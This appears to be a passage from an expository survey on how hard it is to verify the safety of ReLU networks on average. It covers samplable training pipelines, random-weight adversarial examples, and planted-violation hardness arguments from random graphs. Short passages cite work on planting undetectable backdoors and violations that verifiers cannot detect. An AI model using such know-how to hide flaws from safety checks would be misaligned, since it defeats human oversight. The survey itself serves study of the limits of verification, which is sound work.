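A pipeline with three random bits illustrates this. The network is ReLU(wx), with weight w and input x. Two bits choose the starting weight from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Training is a single gradient step of size ½ on one example, input 1 with target 1, under the loss ½(w − 1)². The step replaces w with (w + 1)/2, so the trained weight is 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The third bit chooses the input box, either 0 to 1 or 0 to 2, on which the output must stay below 1.6. On the shorter box the output never exceeds 1.5, so all four networks are safe. On the longer box the maximum output is 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3, so three of the four are unsafe. The eight instances are equally likely, so a random instance is unsafe with probability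 3/8. With a step of size 1, training would take every starting weight to 1, leaving only two instances, each with probability ½.

Real pipelines need small adjustments to fit the definition. Bogdanov and Trevisan require a sampler to halt within a polynomial number of steps whatever its random bits are, though they add that their results also hold under looser definitions, such as polynomial expected time. A run that continues until the loss falls below a target might never stop after an unlucky start, so the program needs a cap on the number of steps. Train must also either generate its own examples or be given a dataset for every n.

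The verifier receives the instance x but not the random bits used to generate it. Those bits may contain more information than the network does. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, warn that a problem can be easier for someone who knows the random bits, and compare this to the difference between posing problems that are hard for others and problems that are hard for oneself. For example, a company that trained a network has the random seed, while an outside auditor may have only the weights.

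### If random NP problems are easy, so is every pipeline

Shai Ben-David, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Michael Luby (1992) asked whether Levin's completeness result extends from computable to samplable distributions, and Impagliazzo and Levin proved that it does. If every NP problem is easy on average when its inputs are uniformly random strings, then every NP problem is easy on average under every samplable distribution, as long as the algorithms may use randomness. This applies to neural network verification, which their paper does not discuss, because the unsafe instances form an NP set and the pipeline is samplable. Under the same premise, then, verification is easy on average for every polynomial-time pipeline.

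Bogdanov and Trevisan give a proof that also covers errorless algorithms. Applied to training, it uses the problem "do these random bits lead to an unsafe instance?" This is an NP problem, because anyone can check a violation by rerunning the training and evaluating the resulting network. Its inputs are uniformly random, so by assumption some algorithm A answers it on all but a small fraction of the bit strings. The verifier has only the network and the property, however, and must first find bits that produce them. This could be infeasible if training were a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on a random output, but one-way functions cannot exist if uniformly random NP problems are easy. Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that in that case, for most outputs, an efficient algorithm can choose almost uniformly among all the strings that lead there. The verifier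 uses this algorithm to recover a string and then runs A on it.

The inverter has to choose almost uniformly among the strings that produce an instance. Suppose that 100 strings produce each instance and that A fails on one of them. If the inverter always returned that string, the verifier would fail on every instance, even though A fails on only 1% of strings. A uniformly random choice lowers the verifier's failure rate to 1%. To reach a total failure probability of δ, the proof allows δ/3 for A and δ/3 for each of the two places where recovered strings replace the original ones. The verifier also remains errorless, because it can rerun the pipeline on the recovered string and answer "don't know" if the result is a different instance.

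The proof that Impagliazzo and Levin published in 1990 turns each instance into a uniformly random puzzle instead. Suppose a pipeline uses 1,000 random bits and 2⁷⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings lead to x, so that x has probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. The reduction picks a random set of 2³⁰⁰ strings, which contains on average one string that leads to x. It also picks a random hash function that assigns 301 bits to every instance. Solving the puzzle means finding a string in the set that leads to an unsafe instance with the same hash as x, and finding a violation for that instance. The probability that any other instance from the set shares this hash is at most 2³⁰⁰ × 2⁻³⁰¹ = ½, so a solution often belongs to x itself. A uniformly random 301-bit string equals the hash of x with probability 2⁻³⁰¹, which is half the probability of x, so the domination condition holds. The reduction isn't given the probability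 of x, so it can't compute the number 301, but it can guess the number from about 1,000 possibilities and try again after a wrong guess. This version works only for algorithms that may err.

Levin's tiling puzzle with random tiles is therefore at least as hard on average as verifying networks from any polynomial-time training procedure. An efficient algorithm for random tilings would yield an efficient verifier for those networks.

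Deciding whether a violation exists also differs from finding one. Suppose that the violations of some instance, written in binary, are 01 and 10. Asking separately whether some violation has a 1 in its first position and whether some violation has a 1 in its second gives "yes" both times, but 11 is not a violation. Ben-David and colleagues solved this problem by adding random conditions until, with reasonable probability, only one solution is left, so that the answers give its bits. They proved that if all NP decision problems are easy on average under uniform inputs, so are the corresponding search problems.

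### Verification in Impagliazzo's five worlds

Whether the theorem's premise is true depends on which of five possible worlds we live in. Impagliazzo described these worlds in the 1995 article that introduced Heuristica. The last column of the table contains inferences about verification drawn from his descriptions.

| World | What is true there | Verification of networks from polynomial-time pipelines |
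|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equivalent in practice | Easy for every network |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Easy on average for every pipeline |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but no one-way functions exist | Hard for some pipelines, but nobody can reliably plant a violation that others cannot find |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Hard for some pipelines, even if their operator knows a violation |
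| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | As in Minicrypt |

*The Five Worlds of Impagliazzo* (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011) defines Heuristica using only uniformly random inputs, while Impagliazzo's definition covers every samplable distribution. By the theorem, the two definitions are equivalent for randomised algorithms.

Even in Heuristica, verification could become slow, because the time to solve an instance may depend on the time spent producing it. Impagliazzo's example is a chain of mathematical problems in which each solution leads to the next problem. A developer who retrains a network on the violations that a verifier finds, and then verifies it again, creates a similar chain. Suppose that solving an instance always takes twice as long as producing it, and that retraining takes negligible time. The first network takes time T to produce and 2T to verify. The second has taken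 3T to produce, including the time spent on the first, and needs 6T to verify. The third has taken 9T to produce, and the tenth 3⁹T, or 19,683T. In Algorithmica, the time spent producing an instance would not affect the time needed to solve it.

Pessiland and Minicrypt differ in whether someone can create a hard instance and know its answer. In Minicrypt, an operator can pick a random string w and a one-way function f, then build a network whose output reaches the threshold only on inputs that f maps to f(w). The operator knows that w is a violation, but finding any violation without that knowledge amounts to inverting f. *On Generating Hard Instances of Problems in NP* describes a single generator that produces instances with known solutions and resists all polynomial-time attacks if any such generator does. Combining it with a reduction to verification would give a universal method for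 planting violations.

Bogdanov and Trevisan write that researchers believe one-way functions exist, which would exclude the first three worlds. If they are right, the premise that random NP problems are easy is false, and the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce easy instances. The theorem's contrapositive is more useful, because it implies that a proof that some pipeline's networks are hard to verify on average would also prove that random tilings are hard, and therefore that P ≠ NP. With present techniques, a hardness theorem about trained networks must therefore rest on an unproven assumption.

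### Gradient training on contrived pipelines

From here on, we assume that some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution. A training pipeline that produces hard verification instances is then easy to construct. The pipeline draws a random instance of the hard problem, translates it into a 3-SAT formula, and uses Sälzer and Lange's reduction to write the formula as a ReLU network. Training starts from this network, on data labeled by the network itself. The squared error is zero on every example, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The trained network therefore fits its data perfectly and is hard to verify. Bogdanov and Trevisan observe more generally that, under the same assumption, every NP-hard problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, "albeit a very unnatural one".

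One could object that training contributed nothing here, since the formula was already in the starting weights. A result in Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) partly answers this objection. In their setting, a learner sees random inputs labeled by an unknown function, which is drawn from some distribution over functions. If some polynomial-time algorithm learns such functions from polynomially many examples, then stochastic gradient descent on a suitable polynomial-size network matches its accuracy up to a vanishing error. A polynomial-time program constructs the architecture and starting weights without access to the function to be learned. For any constant k, a single starting network works for every function distribution that some algorithm learns with at most nᵏ examples and nᵏ time per example. The result still holds when there are small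 errors in every weight at every step.

The network achieves this by running the other algorithm inside itself. Its weights serve as memory, its neurons carry out the algorithm's logical operations, and each gradient step writes new information into the weights. Abbe and Sandon's proof uses one training example per step, which matters for learning parity functions. A parity function computes whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the n input bits is even or odd. Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than n examples, so gradient descent with single examples can learn parities too. Gradient descent on the average over all inputs cannot, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. The average gradient therefore contains almost no information about which subset is correct, and a tiny amount of noise hides what remains. For large n, even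 2^(n/10) steps with noise of variance 2^(−n/10) don't achieve an accuracy of ½ + 2^(−n/10).

Ordinary training falls between these extremes, since each step averages over a batch of perhaps a few hundred examples. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what gradient training can learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the computer rounds each gradient. If bρ < 1/8, gradient training can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², it can do no more than statistical-query learning, in which the learner sees only approximate averages over the whole data distribution and cannot learn parities. With gradients rounded to multiples of 2⁻¹², imitation is possible for batches of up to 511 examples, and the limit to statistical queries begins somewhere above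 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The theorems do not settle what happens for batch sizes in between.

Their proof recovers individual examples from batch averages. If b = 4, the gradients might reveal, with an error below 1/8, what fraction of the batch satisfies some yes-or-no condition. The true fraction is a multiple of ¼, so rounding gives it exactly. For example, 0.45 rounds to two examples out of four. The procedure first finds how many examples have 1 as their first bit. If one in four does, it starts a prefix with 1 with probability ¼ and with 0 with probability ¾. It then takes a fresh batch and counts the examples that begin with that prefix. If there is exactly one, the remaining answers reveal its other bits. If there are several, the procedure adds another bit to the prefix in the same way, and if there are none, it tries a new batch. On average, it needs a number of batches proportional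 to n, and the example it obtains follows the data distribution exactly. Once it has enough examples, the network can run any learning algorithm on them.

These constructions use an unusual activation function with five linear pieces. The flat middle piece stops weights from drifting when they should stay fixed. Abbe and colleagues note that ReLU networks can do the same if some weights are frozen during training.

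These theorems probably yield hard verification instances even when training starts from a point that contains no formula, but this is an inference. The training data would describe a random formula, and training would imitate an algorithm that reads the formula and outputs a network that tests assignments against it. The theorems guarantee only that the trained network is accurate on random inputs, and an accurate network can still differ from the intended one in whether it is safe. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, a network that always outputs "not satisfied" errs on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰, yet it is safe where the intended network is unsafe. The proofs, however, simulate the learning algorithm gate by gate, so the simulated predictor would probably keep the violation. A full proof would still have to control the network's output on fractional inputs,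 which were the gap in the original NP-completeness proof.

If hard-on-average NP problems exist, the claim that gradient descent gives easy instances can therefore hold only for restricted pipelines. Large batches and coarse gradients are not enough. They prevent the imitation of arbitrary algorithms, but the pipeline that labels its own data has zero gradients at every batch size and precision. A theorem would also have to restrict the starting weights, for instance to independent random values, and probably the data. Abbe and Sandon similarly conclude that nobody can prove limits on deep learning without such constraints.

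### The universal distribution

The universal distribution is the contrived distribution that makes the average case as hard as the worst case. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, where no valid program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)), so simple objects are likely and patternless ones are rare. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) proved that under this distribution, the mean running time of any algorithm that always halts is within a constant factor of its worst-case time.

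The proof uses the fact that the worst instance has a short description. Let T(n) be the longest time a verifier takes on any instance of size n, and let xₙ be the first instance, in alphabetical order, on which it takes that long. A short program can find xₙ by running the verifier on every instance of size n. The universal distribution therefore gives xₙ at least 1/C of the probability it gives to all instances of size n, where C does not depend on n. The mean running time on instances of size n is then at least T(n)/C.

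Their example is the sorting algorithm Quicksort. Basic Quicksort takes time of order n log n on a random list and n² on a list that is already sorted. Sorted lists have high probability under the universal distribution because they are easy to describe, so the average time rises to order n². The same holds for algorithms that may err. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that if a polynomial-time algorithm is wrong with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution, it is wrong on only finitely many inputs. If it were wrong on some input of a large size n, the first such input could be described in about log n + 2 log log n bits, so its probability would be larger than 1/n³.

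Li and Vitanyi argue that an average over the universal distribution is more meaningful in practice than one over uniform inputs, because real instances come from programs and tend to have short descriptions. Trained networks are instances of this kind. A million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits, and most choices of weights can't be described in many fewer. But if a 100,000-bit program generates its own data and trains the network from 1,000 random bits, then K(x) is at most about 101,000 bits.

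This doesn't make trained networks hard to verify. If the shortest program for a pipeline has p bits, the universal distribution gives every instance at least about 2⁻ᵖ times the probability that the pipeline gives it. A verifier that rarely fails under the universal distribution therefore rarely fails on the pipeline's networks, once n is large enough to outweigh the factor 2ᵖ. The reverse does not follow, because the pipeline may never produce the hard instances. The instance xₙ is likely under the universal distribution only because a short program can find it by exhaustive search, and no training run performs such a search. The constant C is also very large. Li and Vitanyi show that it grows exponentially with the length of the program that locates the worst instances. If that program has 10,000 bits and the verifier's worst case is 2ᵏ steps, the theorem guarantees a mean of only about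 2^(k−10,000) steps, which is about one step or less unless k exceeds 10,000.

A version of the universal distribution that includes only time-limited programs comes closer to real training. Antunes and Fortnow (2005) showed in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* that under a reasonable hardness assumption, this version is samplable and universal among samplable distributions. A verifier that works well on average under this distribution therefore also works well on average on the instances from any polynomial-time pipeline. The distribution is still a mixture of all efficient programs, most of which have nothing to do with learning from data.

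### Why nobody has formalised ordinary training

None of these results determines how hard it is to verify an image classifier trained in the usual way. A theorem about such classifiers needs a distribution for every size n, but each real dataset has a fixed input size. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so every network for it has 3,072 inputs. If only the width of a single hidden layer grows, the algorithm that lists all linear regions runs in polynomial time in the worst case, with an exponent of 3,072. At width 1,000 its bound is 10⁹²¹⁶ regions, which is polynomial in the width but too large to be useful. If the depth grows instead, verification is NP-complete even with a single input, so worst-case theory doesn't settle how hard typical instances are, and an average-case analysis is needed.

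Making the number of inputs grow requires inventing a sequence of datasets. Enlarging existing pictures adds pixels but no detail. Photographing new scenes at ever higher resolution produces a finite collection, not a rule for every n. Synthetic data, such as clusters of random points, can be generated at every size, but a theorem about them would not automatically apply to photographs.

The definition must also specify how width, depth, number of training examples, number of steps and step size scale together, because each affects the trained network. Even if each could only stay constant, grow like √n or grow like n, there would be 3⁵ = 243 different sequences of pipelines, and verification might be easy for some and hard for others. Practitioners choose these quantities by trial and error for each project, so current practice doesn't determine which sequence to use.

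Even with all of this fixed, there is no usable formula for the probability of the trained weights. Proofs about random 3-SAT depend on such formulas, which are simple because the clauses are independent. Starting weights are usually independent too, but after one gradient step each weight depends on the data and on many other weights. Outside simplified settings, such as networks of infinite width, the only general expression is the definition of Dₙ, which counts the random strings that lead to a given network. For a pipeline with 1,000 random bits, that means checking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. A general shortcut is unlikely, since Impagliazzo and Levin point out that for samplable distributions one generally cannot even tell efficiently whether an output has the highest probability or probability zero. A proof about typical networks therefore needs some other property of the distribution that can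 be used in calculations.

### Does it matter for finite networks?

An engineer may object that asymptotic hardness is irrelevant to deployed networks, because they have a fixed size and a theorem about n tending to infinity might apply only at sizes nobody will ever build, as with the new algorithms for 3-SAT. A polynomial bound with an exponent of 3,072 has no practical use, and an exponential bound can be harmless if the exponent is small at the sizes in use. Impagliazzo sets aside whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible.

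This is a good argument against relying on asymptotic theorems alone, but it does not remove the need for a sampler. Complexity theory also defines hardness for a single input size. Bogdanov and Trevisan use a definition in which a yes-or-no function is (S, δ)-hard for a distribution if every circuit of size at most S gives the wrong answer with probability greater than δ. For verification, one could fix a pipeline, set S to 10¹⁵ and δ to 1%, and ask whether the function "is this instance unsafe?" is (S, δ)-hard. The limit on circuit size also rules out a lookup table of every answer when a pipeline has a 64-bit seed and a fixed property, since it can produce up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ instances, far too many to list in a circuit of size 10¹⁵. But someone must specify the distribution before the definition can be applied, and proving such a lower bound for verification is far beyond current techniques.

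Empirical claims have the same requirement. Suppose someone reports that the median verification time doubles with every 100 additional neurons, for widths between 100 and 1,600. The median is over random seeds and properties, and the trend depends on whether the wider networks trained for longer or on more data. Once the sampler is fixed, the claim can be tested without a formula for the weights. If a verifier settles all of 300 independently drawn instances at one size, its failure probability at that size is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a verifier with a 1% failure rate would have no failures only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Extrapolating to larger sizes requires either a theorem or an assumption about how the trend continues.

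Theorems are easier to prove for a pipeline with no training steps, because its weights are independent and have a known distribution. Its networks can also be made larger without a dataset, although nobody would deploy them.

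## Networks with random weights

The simplest pipeline with no training steps draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution. If the program rounds each weight to a fixed number of bits, the resulting distribution is computable in Levin's sense. Several theorems show that violations in such networks are easy to find. Certifying the safe instances is a separate problem, and most of the evidence about it comes from conjectures about related random problems.

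### Violations one gradient step away

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ReLU(w_ℓ · x), with ℓ running from 1 to k.

Each entry of the weight vector w_ℓ is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/d, and each output sign a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The property to verify is that the output keeps its sign at every point within distance R of x, so the allowed inputs fill a ball instead of a box.

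Each product w_ℓ · x is a standard Gaussian, so the square of its ReLU has mean ½. The random signs make the terms of the sum uncorrelated. Hence f(x) has mean 0 and variance ½ at every width, which gives it a typical size of about 0.7.

The gradient also has length about 0.7. It equals 1/√k times the sum of a_ℓ w_ℓ over the active units (those with positive input). About k/2 units are active, each w_ℓ has length close to 1, and different weight vectors are nearly perpendicular when d is large. The gradient's squared length is therefore about (1/k) × (k/2) = ½.

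If f were exactly linear near x, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along or against the gradient would bring the output to zero. This ratio behaves like |Z| for a standard Gaussian Z, because the numerator is the absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7 and the denominator is close to 0.7. A step of length 1 should then flip the sign in 68% of random networks, a step of length 2 in 95% and a step of length 3 in 99.7%. These step lengths do not depend on d, while the input's length grows as √d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, so a step of length 3 changes the input by only 5%.

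Random testing would miss these violations. A step of length 1 in a random direction changes the output by only about 0.7/√d, or 0.013. The gradient step works because it moves all 3,072 inputs slightly, each in the direction that pushes the output toward a violation.

The estimate assumes that f is close enough to linear. A step of length 2 perpendicular to x turns the input vector by about 2 degrees, which changes the sign of w_ℓ · x for about 1.1% of the hidden units. The gradient then changes by about 15% of its length, too little to spoil the estimate. But this calculation assumes a direction that does not depend on the weights, and the attack's direction depends on all of them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change for every direction at once. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, a single gradient step of length at most C√log(1/γ) flips the sign of f, where C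 is a constant. They add that a step along the sum of all a_ℓ w_ℓ, which is the same direction for every x, would also work.

For boxes, the best move changes every coordinate by the full permitted amount r, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry. The gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, so the output changes by about 0.8 × r√d × ‖∇f‖, and the output's sign flips once r exceeds about 1.25|Z|/√d. For the median network with 3,072 inputs, that threshold is r ≈ 0.015.

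An errorless heuristic can take one gradient step and output "unsafe" if the sign changes and "don't know" otherwise. By the theorem, its failure probability is at most 1/n when the radius is a suitable multiple of √log n, which is still tiny compared with √d. At such radii the typical instance is unsafe, and one backward pass is enough to show it. This does not establish average polynomial time, because the theorem does not bound a complete verifier's running time on the exceptional networks.

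### Assumptions on width and depth

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind, for networks that narrow sharply from layer to layer. The proof shows, without requiring near-linearity, that the gradient's norm stays above some constant throughout a ball of radius about √log d around x. With high probability the output at x is smaller than √log d, so gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) must bring it to zero before leaving the ball.

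Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers narrow. They track how a small ball of inputs spreads as it passes through the network. The narrowest layer the ball has passed through limits the dimension of its image, and therefore the number of points at which they have to check the gradient.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width by handling the attack's dependence on the weights differently. The products w_ℓ · x alone determine which units are active. For Gaussian weights, the parts of the vectors w_ℓ perpendicular to x are independent of these products, so once the products are fixed, the gradient is exactly a multiple of x plus a Gaussian vector perpendicular to x. Further conditioning of this kind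 gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the gradient step. The function then has to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in a whole ball.

Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position of the input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) uses the fact that rotating the input does not change the distribution of a random network's output, so a fixed input behaves like a randomly rotated one. If the output is positive on a substantial share of the rotated inputs and negative on another, almost every rotated input is close to both sets. The proof gives no method for finding a nearby input where the output has the opposite sign. The distance it guarantees is small only if each position has many numbers, and a pixel in a colour image has only three.

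| Theorem | Networks | Condition on width | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, constant depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Gradient flow finds it |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | Between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, constant depth | Narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
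| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activations | Tends to infinity, with no upper limit | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional ReLU, constant depth | Channels grow faster than the logarithm of the input size | Exists, but no algorithm |

Taken literally, some of these conditions exclude networks of realistic size. With every unspecified constant set to 1, the ReLU theorem of Bubeck and colleagues for 3,072 inputs requires at least 198,000 hidden units but also at most about 80, so no network can meet both bounds. Bartlett and colleagues assume in their proof that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max the largest width. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, that layer would need about 10⁷⁸⁰ units. The estimates with |Z| do not involve these constants, and Bubeck and colleagues report experiments that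 support the conclusion for random networks with several layers.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the depth grows polynomially with d, a random ReLU network can, with constant probability, compute a nearly constant function, which has no violations. This happens because random ReLU layers shrink the angles between inputs. If the layers are very wide, two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 degrees after two and about 5 degrees after 100. At the same radius, the typical instance can therefore be safe if the sampler increases depth with size, but is unsafe if it increases only width.

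The scale of the input also matters if the units have thresholds. Montanari and Wu give the example of the activation max(0, t − 1). If the norm of x is much smaller than √d, the hidden units receive values far below 1 and output zero, so a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

### Certifying at smaller radii

At radius R = 0.1, the linear estimate implies that about 92% of random networks with one hidden layer are safe, because |Z| exceeds 0.1 with that probability. A verifier still has to prove safety for the particular network it receives, and branch and bound could take very long to do so. A hidden unit is unstable if |w_ℓ · x| is below about 0.1, which holds for 8% of the units. With 3,072 hidden units, about 245 are unstable, which gives up to 2²⁴⁵ cases.

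A much simpler certificate often works. Let σ be the largest singular value of the matrix of hidden weights, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and the output weights a_ℓ/√k form a vector of length 1. Moving the input by R therefore changes the output by at most σR, so the instance is safe whenever |f(x)| > σR. Computing σ takes polynomial time, and for Gaussian weights σ is close to 1 + √(k/d).

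If k = d, then σ is about 2, and at R = 0.1 this certificate proves 78% of the networks safe. An attack identifies the 8% that are unsafe, which leaves 14% that are safe but unproved. The certificate gets worse as the network gets wider. With k = 100d, σ is about 11 and the certified share falls to 12%, although 92% of the networks are still safe. A better verifier might certify the remaining safe networks, or there might be no efficient way to do so.

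### The planted-instance argument

The main technique for showing that a gap of this kind cannot be closed is to hide violations. Let D be the distribution of typical instances, and let P be the planted distribution, whose instances contain a violation with probability at least 1 − η. Suppose that no efficient test can tell the two apart, meaning that for every efficient yes-or-no test, the probability of a "yes" differs by at most ε between D and P.

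Now take any efficient sound verifier, and let p be the probability that it certifies an instance from D. Because it is sound, it certifies an instance from P with probability at most η. But "the verifier answers 'safe'" is itself an efficient yes-or-no test, so p and the corresponding probability under P differ by at most ε. Hence

p ≤ ε + η.

If both are negligible, the verifier certifies only a negligible share of the typical instances, even if almost all of them are safe.

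For example, suppose a verifier certified 5% of networks from D, and P contained only unsafe networks. Someone with 100 networks from one of the two distributions could run the verifier on all of them. If they came from P, it would certify none. If they came from D, it would certify about five, and the chance that it certified none would be 0.6%. The verifier would therefore be a good detector of planted violations.

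The argument depends on soundness, because a program that always answers "safe" may be right on almost every instance from D but is wrong on every instance from P. Unlike an average-case reduction, planting does not have to satisfy the domination condition, so the planted instances may be extremely rare under D as long as efficient algorithms cannot distinguish D from P.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that such indistinguishable pairs exist for one standard way of training on random features. It also gives a similar result for random ReLU networks.

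### Cuts of random graphs

Random graphs give a family of networks for which researchers know both the true maximum and the best efficient bound. A cut of a graph divides its vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Take a network with one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex i and the output

g(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges of the graph and each term takes two ReLUs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, observes that the maximum of g over the box is the size of the graph's largest cut. If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs describe a cut and g counts its edges. No other point does better. With the other inputs fixed, g is convex in xᵢ, so moving xᵢ to one of its two limits does not lower the output. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a cut. For a triangle, the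 maximum is 2, because no division into two groups separates all three pairs.

We now choose the graph uniformly at random among those with n vertices in which every vertex has 100 neighbours. It has 50n edges, so the network has 100n hidden units. The property to verify is that the output stays below c times the number of edges.

The linear bounds that verifiers usually start with are useless here. Interval arithmetic bounds each |xᵢ − xⱼ| by 1, so it allows a cut of 100% of the edges. With z = xᵢ − xⱼ, the straight-line bound replaces ReLU(z) with (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) with (−z + 1)/2. These add up to 1, so this bound also allows 100%.

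The smallest eigenvalue λ of the graph's adjacency matrix A gives a much better bound. A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Let sᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on which group vertex i is in. In the product sᵀAs, each edge within a group counts +2 and each edge of the cut counts −2, so the share of edges in the cut is ½ − sᵀAs/(200n). Since sᵀAs is at least nλ, this share is at most ½ − λ/200. Bandeira, Banks and colleagues trace this method to Alan Hoffman in *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities in Random Graphs* (2020). They also cite Joel Friedman's theorem that λ is close to −2√99 ≈ −19.90 for a large random graph of this kind, which gives a certified bound of about 59.95% of the edges.

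The true maximum is lower. For random graphs of large degree d, Dembo, Montanari and Sen showed that the largest cut contains about a ½ + P*/√d fraction of the edges, where P* ≈ 0.7632 is a constant from the physics of disordered magnets. At d = 100 this gives 57.6%. The formula's error is small compared with 1/√d only when d is large, so the last digit is approximate. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and 50,000 edges, the largest cut would have about 28,800 edges, while the upper bound from the eigenvalue is about 29,975.

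When the threshold c is below 57.6%, almost every sampled instance is unsafe. Above 59.95%, almost every instance is safe and an eigenvalue computation certifies it. Between these values, almost every instance is safe, but no known polynomial-time method certifies this for large n and d, apart from improvements that vanish as d grows.

To argue that no such method exists, one has to plant a cut of more than 57.6% that efficient tests cannot detect. The obvious construction, which fixes two equal groups and draws a random graph with the desired share of edges crossing between them, fails because efficient tests detect the planted cut once that share exceeds ½(1 + 1/√99), or 55.0%. This threshold is below the largest cut of an ordinary random graph. The planted groups, combined with the graph's random fluctuations, produce a conspicuous eigenvalue. By the corresponding formula for Gaussian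 matrices, a planted cut of 59% would produce an eigenvalue near −23.5, well outside the usual range.

Bandeira, Banks and colleagues plant more carefully, giving every vertex the same split of neighbours, for example 41 in its own group and 59 in the other. The vector s is then an exact eigenvector with eigenvalue 41 − 59 = −18, which is within the usual range, and the planting does not disturb the other eigenvectors. With 40 and 60 neighbours instead, the eigenvalue would be −20, which is outside that range and easy to detect. They conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect a slightly noisy version of the planting unless its eigenvalue is outside the usual range.

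If they are right, no efficient sound verifier certifies almost all typical instances for any c below 59%. At degree 100, this leaves the interval between 59% and 59.95% unexplained, because the number of neighbours must be an integer. The interval shrinks as the degree grows, so for large degrees the eigenvalue bound is essentially the best possible.

### Gaussian output weights

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem, which comes from the same physics, replaces the graph with Gaussian weights. Let W be a symmetric n-by-n matrix whose entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. The task is to maximise (1/n)sᵀWs over all vectors s with entries ±1. This is also a verification problem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Apart from a constant that does not depend on the inputs, the objective equals

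N(x) = −(4/n) Σ Wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

at the corners of the box, where the sum runs over all pairs i < j and xᵢ = (sᵢ + 1)/2. The convexity argument fails because the output weights can be negative, but an averaging argument replaces it. Pick a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1, and round each xᵢ up to 1 if it exceeds t and down to 0 otherwise. Two inputs then round to different values with probability |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so N(x) is the average of N over the rounded points. At least one corner therefore has an output no smaller than N(x), and the maximum over the box is the maximum over the ±1 vectors.

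Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, compare searching and certifying for this problem. The true maximum tends to 2P* ≈ 1.5264. Taking the signs of the top eigenvector's entries gives a solution with value 4/π ≈ 1.27. Montanari's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the maximum in polynomial time, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. With a threshold of 1.5, an efficient attack therefore finds a violation in almost every instance.

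An efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal solution here without being able to prove that it is nearly optimal. The largest eigenvalue of W is close to 2, which proves that the maximum is at most about 2. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein give evidence that, for any constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm certifies a bound of 2 − ε for almost all W. They expect the same to hold for algorithms that succeed on any constant fraction of W. At a threshold of 1.7, almost every instance would be safe, but if they are right, efficient verifiers could not prove it.

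The planted distribution keeps the eigenvalues of W but rotates its top eigenvectors so that their span nearly contains a random ±1 vector, which then has a value close to 2. Adding a multiple of that vector's matrix to W instead would again create a conspicuous eigenvalue. Detecting the hidden vector means distinguishing a random subspace from one that contains a ±1 vector.

### Sum-of-squares and low-degree evidence

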